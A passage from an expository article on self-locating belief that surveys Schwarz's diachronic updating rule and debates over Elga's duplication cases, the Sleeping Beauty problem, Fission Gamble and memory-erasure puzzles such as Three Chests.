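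Elga supports this with a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight and toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes up, his credence in heads should be 0.1, and it should stay there if he learns that he is Al. Elga argues that it should also be 0.1 if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. "Al and tails" must therefore be as likely as "duplicate and tails", since replacing one with the other doesn't change the odds of heads. It follows, with a little more algebra, that Al should give equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate.

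To defend the disputed step, Elga changes the case so that the coin decides who wakes up. Al wakes up if it lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, while the other stays in a coma. Elga thinks that if Al wakes up, he should still have credence 0.1 in heads. Al would be wrong to say "I made it!" with relief, because the duplicate would have had just as much reason to say it.

Schwarz's rule gives a different answer if the duplicate isn't one of Al's successors. Every possibility in which the coin lands tails then ends with Al in a coma, so all his credence moves to heads. Judged by his beliefs the night before, this is an excellent plan, since he will be right whenever he wakes up. But it is a terrible plan if the duplicate's beliefs count too, because nine times out of ten the person who wakes up will be the duplicate, who is wrongly certain that he is Al.

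A lot therefore depends on who counts as a successor. Schwarz admits that the duplicate in Vat might count as you. If it did, his own rule with an even split would also leave you with a credence of 1/2. He can't exclude the duplicate just because it is newly made, since machines also build Fred's successors from scratch. He suggests changing the story so that the duplicate starts as a copy of someone else's brain and then changes randomly until it happens to match yours. That makes it much easier to deny that its beliefs are an updated version of yours. But the change doesn't help with Dr Evil's case, since his duplicate may well have been copied from him.

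In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson argues against Elga's principle of equal credence on the grounds that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. His argument casts doubt on the figure of 1/2, but it doesn't show that you should keep your old confidence. An evidentialist could also say that evidence always favours being an ordinary person over being a brain in a vat. Schwarz replies with a case in which aliens make a perfect duplicate of Earth and, ten years later, turn everyone on the original Earth into brains in vats. If you know their plan and have kept track of time, he thinks you should end up confident that you are a brain in a vat. An evidentialist with a bias against vats would disagree even more with that conclusion.

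### Four reasons to keep the earlier belief

Schwarz first argues that you shouldn't revise a belief because of news you already considered irrelevant to it. On Monday you knew that you would switch on the duplicate on Friday, and you were still confident that you would be an ordinary person then. On Friday everything goes as expected, so you have no new reason to doubt that you are an ordinary person.

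His second argument is about accuracy. If you think you might be the duplicate, you no longer know that you were once a child or where you went to school. You could have predicted on Monday that following your evidence would make your beliefs less accurate.

You could also lose money. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. By Saturday you are unsure whether you did, so you sell it for 60 cents and lose 30 cents. Schwarz's point is that you could have foreseen and avoided this loss, even though the bookmaker may not profit, since he might have to offer the duplicate a similar deal.

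The fourth argument is that evidentialism would let you manipulate your own beliefs. Suppose you find a lump in your neck and are terrified that it might be cancer. You could have someone make 100 copies of you, all with harmless lumps. On your evidence, you would then probably be one of the copies, so you could stop worrying. Elga noticed a similar problem. Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with brains in vats that share his experiences and will be tortured if they surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands more of its own, and Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth depending on a "brain race".

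An evidentialist might reply that these are just the unfortunate effects of losing information. Schwarz answers that nothing in Vat forces you to lose any, since you could keep your earlier beliefs.

### Fission Gamble

Evidentialists could also avoid the problem in the Vat case by counting genuine memories as evidence. You remember going to school, while the duplicate only seems to remember it. Schwarz argues that this solution fails in some cases of memory erasure and in another case he calls Fission Gamble.

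You and your friend Pedro go to sleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads. If it lands heads, the experimenter puts you in one of 100 identical rooms and splits Pedro into 99 copies, who go into the other rooms. If it lands tails, Pedro gets one room and 99 copies of you get the rest. Everyone then wakes up. You know the setup, and you can tell that you aren't Pedro or one of his copies.

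Before you went to sleep, your credence in heads was 0.99. Your evidence now points elsewhere. If the coin landed heads, only one person in 100 isn't a Pedro, and if it landed tails, 99 in 100 aren't. Treating the rooms as equally likely, we get

P(heads | not Pedro) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

Schwarz thinks your credence in heads should stay at 0.99. His rule moves that 0.99 to your single successor in the heads case and divides the remaining 0.01 among your 99 successors in the tails case. You expected to wake up in a room like this and not to be Pedro, so nothing you learn changes your total credence in either outcome.

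Schwarz also rejects the answer that your credence in heads should be 1. That answer would follow if people couldn't survive being split, because the copies then couldn't have genuine memories of going to sleep, and having such memories would prove that the coin landed heads. He argues that if copies didn't count as your successors, you could refute the many-worlds theory just by waking up.

In this case, the only copies of you come from the splitting machine, so Schwarz doesn't have to explain why some other duplicate isn't your successor. But his argument from accuracy now depends on averaging the copies' errors rather than adding them up. With averaging, the expected squared error is about 0.01 for a credence of 0.99 and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. With adding, both outcomes have the same weight, because 0.99 × 1 equals 0.01 × 99, so the best credence is 0.5, which is the evidentialist's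 answer. Schwarz acknowledges a similar doubt about betting, since it isn't clear how to count your winnings if there are 99 of you.

### Why should earlier beliefs matter?

Suppose you wake up in one of these rooms with no record of what you believed last night. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that those beliefs affect what you should believe now only if they have left some trace in your present state of mind. Sarah Moss calls this general approach time-slice epistemology.

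Hedden considers Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day. Frank seems irrational, but a conference full of physicists who disagree with one another does not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists at the conference have different evidence while Frank's evidence stays the same, not because people have a special duty to agree with their past selves. If everyone believes what their evidence supports, their beliefs will usually be stable even without such a duty.

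Hedden also argues that rationality depends on your perspective, and that your perspective is your present state of mind. If a machine destroys someone in New York and makes copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco, we can work out what each copy should believe from its evidence, without knowing whether either is the original person. Schwarz agrees that identity doesn't matter, but relies on a connection between earlier and later beliefs. Hedden asks why any such connection should matter, since it isn't evidence about the question at hand. He asks why, if you learned what three equally well-informed people believed yesterday, you should favour the one who was you.

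This objection is especially strong in Vat. You and the duplicate are in the same state of mind, but your confidence is supposed to be rational because of a past that the duplicate doesn't have. You can't tell by introspection whether you have that past.

Schwarz replies that the objection misunderstands diachronic norms, which govern the process by which one belief state turns into the next. They don't require someone who has just woken up to find their old credences and adopt them again. The old beliefs matter because the process starts from them, even if no one has access to them later.

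Schwarz gives an everyday example in which you watch someone put two apples in an empty box and then take one out. You should believe one is left, which requires you to keep the information that two went in. A defender of the time-slice view would say that what you should believe depends on whether you still remember the two apples. Schwarz thinks an ideally rational agent would remember, although forgetting can be reasonable for people with limited memories.

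Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, also argues that diachronic norms apply to processes. Reasoning can be rational or irrational even if we can't see this by looking at one moment, just as an arrow moves even though it doesn't move at any single instant. But Podgorski is willing to grant that present evidence determines what you should believe at each moment. Schwarz needs a stronger claim, because in Vat he wants the process to leave you with a belief that your present evidence doesn't support.

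In his reply, *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden allows that there may be norms for reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic norms about what to believe at a given time. If the basic norm is to follow your present evidence, good reasoning in Vat should leave you unsure who you are. To reject this conclusion, Schwarz has to treat at least some norms of belief change as basic. In *Dynamic rationality*, he writes that he doesn't think he and Meacham have convinced anyone that their rule is correct. But those who side with Hedden have to explain why it would be rational to feel reassured about the lump in your neck after ordering 100 healthy copies of yourself.

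## Agents whose memories are erased, and the Sleeping Beauty problem

Fred has two successors after tails because a machine builds two people. Resetting someone's memory can have the same effect on one person's beliefs. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) describes the best-known example. In Schwarz's version, researchers tell Beauty on Sunday that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they will wake her on both days, but on Monday night they will reset her mind so that she wakes up on Tuesday in exactly the same state as on Monday. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

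### Four answers

Elga argues for 1/3. If Beauty learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so she should give "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" equal credence. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers don't need the result until Monday night and might not have tossed the coin yet. "Heads and Monday" is therefore as likely as "tails and Monday", so the three possibilities get 1/3 each.

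Halfers reply that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and that she has learned nothing relevant since, because she always knew she would wake up like this. They disagree among themselves about what day she should think it is and what she should believe if someone tells her it is Monday.

| View | Heads, on waking | Monday, on waking | Heads, once told it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
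| Lewisian halfing | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfing | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Steadfast halfing | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

David Lewis defended Lewisian halfing in 2001. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) proposed a form of double halfing as a hybrid of the two older views. Uncentred conditioning also leads to double halfing, because Beauty wakes up on Monday however the coin lands, so learning that it is Monday doesn't rule out either universe.

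Double halfers have trouble with a case of Titelbaum's in which the researchers also toss a coin on Tuesday, with no effect on Beauty. On their view, her credence in heads is 1/2 for Monday's toss and 1/2 for Tuesday's, but 5/8 for *today's* toss. The 5/8 is the sum of her 1/2 credence in "heads and Monday" and half of her 1/4 credence in "tails and Tuesday". Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, objects that double halfers must let Beauty rely on the known chances for Monday's toss but not for today's. Lewisian halfers also get 5/8, but they already accept that her credence can differ from the known chances.

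### One update, two awakenings

Unmodified, Schwarz's rule leads to steadfast halfing. On Sunday Beauty gives heads and tails credence 1/2 each, and whichever way the coin lands, she next receives information on Monday morning. The rule therefore moves all her credence to Monday, and she wakes up certain that it is Monday. If the coin landed tails, she will be just as certain of this on Tuesday.

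Schwarz first considers a simpler case in which Beauty knows all along that the coin landed tails. Ideally, she would be certain each day which day it is, but the memory erasure makes this impossible. If she is certain on both days that it is Monday, her squared error is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, an average of 0.5. If she gives each day a probability of 1/2, the error is 0.25 on both days. He concludes that when one update fixes an agent's beliefs at several later points, whichever update she chooses, her accuracy at each of those points should count equally.

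In the original puzzle, Beauty's beliefs are reset only if the coin lands tails. Schwarz thinks she should not follow the unmodified rule even after heads, when nobody interferes with her mind and she could follow it throughout. If the right way to update could depend on the unknown result of a coin toss, the best update after heads would make her certain of heads as well as of Monday. She could do so only if she were disposed to become certain of heads however the coin landed, and she would then be right by luck. He holds that rational requirements don't depend on features of a situation that could easily have been different, so Beauty should allow for the reset even if it never happens.

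Schwarz must still choose between averaging and adding up, and he averages, as he did for Fred. Beauty therefore ends up a Lewisian halfer, with the same credences as Fred's successors. Her credence is 1/2 in heads and 3/4 in Monday, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday.

Schwarz shows that on Sunday Beauty would still rather commit herself to a credence of 2/3 in heads than 1/2 for when she hears "it's Monday", even if the researchers tell her the day as soon as she wakes up. When she averages over her awakenings, hearing "it's Monday" after heads has weight 1/2, because it happens at her only awakening, while hearing it after tails has weight 1/4, because it happens at just one of two.

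Most philosophers think of Beauty as someone who has lost track of time. In *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Schwarz argues that this view also supports halfing. Suppose you go to bed knowing that a noise will wake you at 2 a.m. if at least one of two coin tosses lands heads, and at 3 a.m. otherwise. If you wake up with no idea how long you slept, you should be 3/4 confident that it is 2 a.m., just as Beauty should be 3/4 confident that it is Monday. The analogy is unlikely to persuade a thirder, because you wake up only once in this story and Beauty wakes up twice after tails. Schwarz prefers to compare her to Fred.

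### What Beauty's evidence supports

Schwarz agrees with thirders about Beauty's evidence. What she knows about the experiment equally supports the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out "heads and Tuesday" and leaves three equally likely possibilities, and the coin lands heads in only one of them. Her evidence therefore supports heads to degree 1/3.

In this argument, the Tuesday that Beauty sleeps through counts as a situation she might have been in. The philosopher Joel Pust objects that she couldn't consider that possibility, since she would be unconscious. Schwarz replies that she could be dreaming. Fred's case is different because if the coin lands heads, nobody with his memories exists on Tuesday, so there is no fourth possibility for waking up to rule out. Schwarz therefore thinks Fred's evidence arguably supports heads to degree 1/2.

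Schwarz suspects that much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. The answer is 1/3 if we ask what Beauty's present evidence supports, and 1/2 if we ask how her Sunday beliefs should change. The usual argument for 1/2 starts from what she believed on Sunday, while most arguments for 1/3 start from what she knows when she wakes up.

A variant by the philosopher Cian Dorr shows the difference. The researchers wake Beauty on both days and drug her on Monday night however the coin lands. After heads the drug is weaker, and her memories of Monday return within a minute of waking on Tuesday. When she wakes up, she should give each of the four combinations of day and coin result a credence of 1/4. If a minute passes and no memories return, her credence in heads should fall to 1/3. Thirders think the original puzzle is no different. Schwarz agrees that her evidence about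 the coin is the same in both cases, and he accepts 1/3 in cases like Dorr's. But in Dorr's case Beauty knows on Sunday that her new beliefs will recur on Tuesday however the coin lands, while in the original they recur only after tails.

The diagnosis doesn't fit Titelbaum, for example, who reaches 1/3 from norms about how beliefs should change. Schwarz objects that some arguments of this kind require Beauty to work out the date from scratch but let her keep her old opinions about the universe. He sees no good reason to treat the two kinds of belief differently.

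### Bets against both sides

Several philosophers have argued that halfers can be certain to lose money. For example, if Beauty accepts the bets from Fred's case, she loses $1 overall after heads and $4 overall after tails, because after tails she loses $7 on the later bet twice. Schwarz could treat Fred's successors as separate gamblers, but Beauty has to pay all the losses herself.

She falls for this only if she follows causal decision theory and so considers only what her choice will cause. Her choice on one day doesn't affect her choice on the other, so she judges each bet separately and accepts it. If she instead follows evidential decision theory, she treats her choice as a sign of what she does on the other day. She then expects to lose $14 on the later bets after tails and turns them down.

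Schwarz concedes that the bets show a departure from ideal rationality. Someone who could follow his original rule throughout would be safe from them, but the reset prevents Beauty from doing so. He adds that thirders can also accept bets that together lose $1 whether the coin lands heads or tails. On Sunday a thirder accepts a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. On Monday, with credence 1/3 in heads, she accepts one that loses $9 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

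The obvious reply is that an offer made only on Monday tells her what day it is. Her credence in heads would then be 1/2, and she would refuse. Schwarz therefore changes the terms. She can now say "deal" whenever she wakes up, but the bet takes effect only if she says it at every awakening, and after tails it pays the $6 only once. Let q be her confidence that, if the coin landed tails, she says "deal" on the other day. The expected value of saying it is

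(1/3)(−9) + (2/3)(6)q = 4q − 3,

so she should accept if q is at least 3/4. Schwarz sees no reason why she couldn't be that confident.

But she could also be confident that she refuses on the other day, and then, according to causal decision theory, she should refuse today. Some causal decision theorists allow either choice, so on their view she can avoid the loss. If she follows evidential decision theory, she accepts and loses the dollar. So whether these bets count against halfers or thirders depends partly on which decision theory is right.

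### More coins

In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) try to refute every kind of halfer. They change the experiment so that if the coin lands heads, a second toss decides whether Beauty wakes only on Monday or only on Tuesday. If the first toss lands tails, she still wakes on both days.

If she learns that it is Monday, she can rule out heads with a Tuesday awakening. Tails had probability 1/2 and heads with a Monday awakening had 1/4, so Button and colleagues conclude that her credence in heads should now be 1/3. By the same reasoning, it should be 1/3 if she learns that it is Tuesday. Since her credence should be 1/3 whichever day she learns it is, it should be 1/3 already, but halfers say it should be 1/2.

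This is a serious problem for double halfers who use uncentred conditioning, because they accept both of the later figures. Schwarz's rule avoids it because averaging gives each of the four possible awakenings 1/4, and learning that it is Monday rules out both Tuesday awakenings. Beauty's credence in heads is therefore 1/2 before and after she learns the day. The argument doesn't refute every halfer, though Schwarz's answer relies on the same departure from the known odds that made 2/3 hard to accept in the original puzzle.

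Button and colleagues' other argument uses 40,000 numbered coins. The researchers wake Beauty on both days and always erase her memory of Monday. If a coin lands heads, its number appears on a screen on one of the two days, chosen by a second toss. If it lands tails, its number never appears. About 10,000 numbers appear each day, and about a third of the remaining 30,000 or so coins landed heads. If the number of a coin chosen at random on Sunday isn't on the screen, Beauty should be about 1/3 confident that the coin landed heads. They argue that the other coins are irrelevant, so she should be equally confident when there is only one coin.

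In that one-coin case, the researchers wake Beauty on both days and, if the coin lands heads, tell her so on one of them. Schwarz agrees that her credence in heads shouldn't be 1/2 when she hears nothing, and averaging gives 1/3 if the researchers always reset her memory. Button and colleagues say it doesn't matter whether she wakes to hear the result or sleeps through the day, since telling her early is like ending the experiment a day early. Schwarz's view requires it to matter, because waking her gives her Sunday beliefs an extra successor.

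Uncentred conditioning does worse here. Button and colleagues calculate that, with two coins, it gives coin 1 a 3/7 chance of having landed heads if neither number appears but a 1/3 chance if only number 2 appears, even though the coins are unrelated.

### Beauty's dreams

Schwarz's answer in the one-coin case depends on when the researchers reset Beauty's memory. In the version that Button and colleagues describe, the researchers don't reset it if both tosses land heads, and averaging then gives 3/7 instead of 1/3. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that this kind of dependence undermines Schwarz's defence of halfing.

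Ackermans first argues against older defences. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream every night, in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason normally. She has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. She doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, so she gives some credence to "heads and Tuesday". When the researchers wake her, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday", and her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she gave each of the four possibilities 1/4 in the dream, her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

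Lewisian halfers already let Beauty condition on the fact that it is Monday, so they can't easily forbid her to condition on being woken today. They could say that Beauty doesn't dream in the original problem. Ackermans replies that she could still work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed, and asks why she shouldn't hold those beliefs.

Ackermans concedes that the argument doesn't work for Schwarz's version, in which the researchers erase Beauty's memory only after tails. If she were dreaming on Tuesday after heads, she would remember Monday. But in Lewis's version they erase her memory on Monday night however the coin lands, and in Elga's they erase it after every awakening. Averaging gives a different answer for each version.

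| Version | When the researchers erase her memory | Heads, on waking |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, after tails only | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night, always | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every awakening | 3/7 |

The answers differ because of what happens on Wednesday. If Beauty has forgotten Monday and slept through Tuesday, her Wednesday beliefs come directly from her Sunday beliefs. In Lewis's version, heads therefore has two successors, on Monday and Wednesday, with weight 1/4 each. The two tails awakenings also have weight 1/4 each, so on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3. It is odd that what she will remember on Wednesday should affect what she believes on Monday, when she knows it isn't Wednesday.

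Ackermans makes the problem worse with a case in which Beauty wakes a million times after tails, and her memory is reset after each awakening. She learns the date immediately on every day except Monday and Tuesday. Averaging divides the probability of tails among all million days, which implies that on Monday she should be 99.9998 per cent confident of heads.

Ackermans suggests that a halfer could average only over awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart. This restores 1/2 in all three versions and in the million-day case. But an old problem would return in the many-worlds example. Ada's Everett successors see different results, so each would keep the full 1/2 under the revised rule, and her credence in Everett would again rise to 2/3 whatever she saw. A halfer could restrict the revised rule to memory loss, but Schwarz's case for 1/2 depends on treating memory resets and copies alike.

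Ackermans also objects to the revised rule because, if accuracy matters, Beauty should care how accurate she will be after someone tells her that it is Monday, as well as how accurate she is on waking. If both stages count equally and inaccuracy is measured by squared error, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. Schwarz averages only over direct successors, so this calculation doesn't apply to his view. But he then has to explain what a direct successor is, and why Wednesday shouldn't count as one in Lewis's version.

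### What should Beauty believe on Wednesday?

After a talk Schwarz gave in 2009, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran asked how confident Beauty should be on Wednesday, when the experiment is over, that the coin landed heads. The natural answer is 1/2. Thirders have to explain why her credence goes from 1/2 to 1/3 and back. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz admits that the question is surprisingly hard for him too.

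After tails, Beauty's beliefs on Wednesday develop from those she had on Tuesday. Her beliefs on Monday night don't affect them, so "tails and Monday" seems to have no successor. If we drop its 1/4 and rescale the rest, heads rises to 2/3. Schwarz is inclined to accept 2/3 for Fred if, after tails, someone destroys his Monday successor and sends the other one on to a third moon. In that case Fred can be relieved that he is still alive, and his survival is evidence for heads. Beauty can't reasonably think this way about her own survival when she wakes up on Wednesday.

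Schwarz gets back to 1/2 by treating her update as a choice she makes before her last sleep. This is easy with evidential decision theory, because on Wednesday she will have whatever credence she now plans to have. She is equally confident that she will have it after heads and after tails, so 1/2 is best.

Causal decision theory makes things harder, because if it is Monday and the coin landed tails, her present plan will have no effect. Schwarz compares this to buying a ticket that pays $1 on heads. In one tails case you lose x, the price you paid, and in the other you lose y, the price your perfect twin paid. With credence 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each tails case, your expected profit is 1/2 − (3/4)x − (1/4)y. You should pay up to 67 cents if you think your twin paid nothing, but only up to 33 cents if you think your twin paid a dollar. The only stable price for both of you is 50 cents. This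 suggests a credence of 1/2, but Schwarz says he isn't sure how to show it directly. His answer also weakens the comparison with Fred, which he used to reach 1/2 on Monday.

### When you can't prevent the loss

In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz describes a case called Three Chests, in which you risk losing memories whatever you do. A treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, and you give each a probability of 1/3. On Monday an experimenter opens the red chest. If the treasure is there, you see it, but at midnight the experimenter puts you into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty. The same happens with the green chest on Tuesday. The question is what you should believe on Wednesday.

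According to evidentialists who count only genuine memories as evidence, your credence in blue should rise from 1/3 wherever the treasure is, and you could have predicted this on Sunday. If the treasure is in the blue chest, you genuinely remember two empty chests, so you should be almost certain of blue. If it is in the red chest, your only genuine memory is of the empty green one, so your credence in blue should be 1/2. It should also be 1/2 if the treasure is in the green chest, since you then genuinely remember only the empty red one.

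Ideally, you would remember what you saw. If the experimenter only gave you a vivid false memory of an empty chest, you could dismiss it because you knew it was coming. But the full reset makes your later state independent of what you learned. You could stay certain that the treasure is in the red chest only if you were disposed to become certain of that whatever you saw, and this disposition would help only if the treasure was there. Schwarz thinks you should instead give each chest a probability of 1/3, as if you had learned nothing. You should do this even if the treasure is in the blue chest and nobody touches your memory, just as Beauty should allow for a reset after heads.

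The philosopher Timothy Williamson has written that forgetting isn't irrational. Schwarz thinks it is irrational only in the sense that working on a mathematical problem is, since an ideal agent would already know the answer.

Beauty's case complicates the distinction between ideal and non-ideal agents. She may have a perfect memory and still have to depart from the ideal rule, because she can't be sure that nobody will reset her memory. Schwarz concludes that it may be misleading to call conditionalization and his own rule ideal, since these rules are best for agents who know they will always be able to follow them, and someone can lack that knowledge without being irrational.

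Schwarz doesn't have a general rule for everyone else. His principle that all recurrences of a belief count equally covers only cases in which the beliefs will recur whatever the agent does. It doesn't settle what Beauty should believe when the researchers will reset her only if she becomes confident that it is Monday. It also doesn't help if you will lose all your geographical knowledge tonight unless you become confident that the moon is made of cheese.

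Schwarz is inclined to judge an update by the whole future course of the agent's beliefs, but this approach also has problems. Suppose a coin toss tonight decides whether you die soon after waking up (heads) or live a long life (tails). If we average accuracy over your whole future, your first beliefs tomorrow count for much less after tails, so you should wake up confident of heads. If we instead add up the accuracy, and you will forget the danger and never revise your opinion about the coin, you should wake up confident of tails. Schwarz finds both results implausible and regrets that he has no fully general rule to offer.
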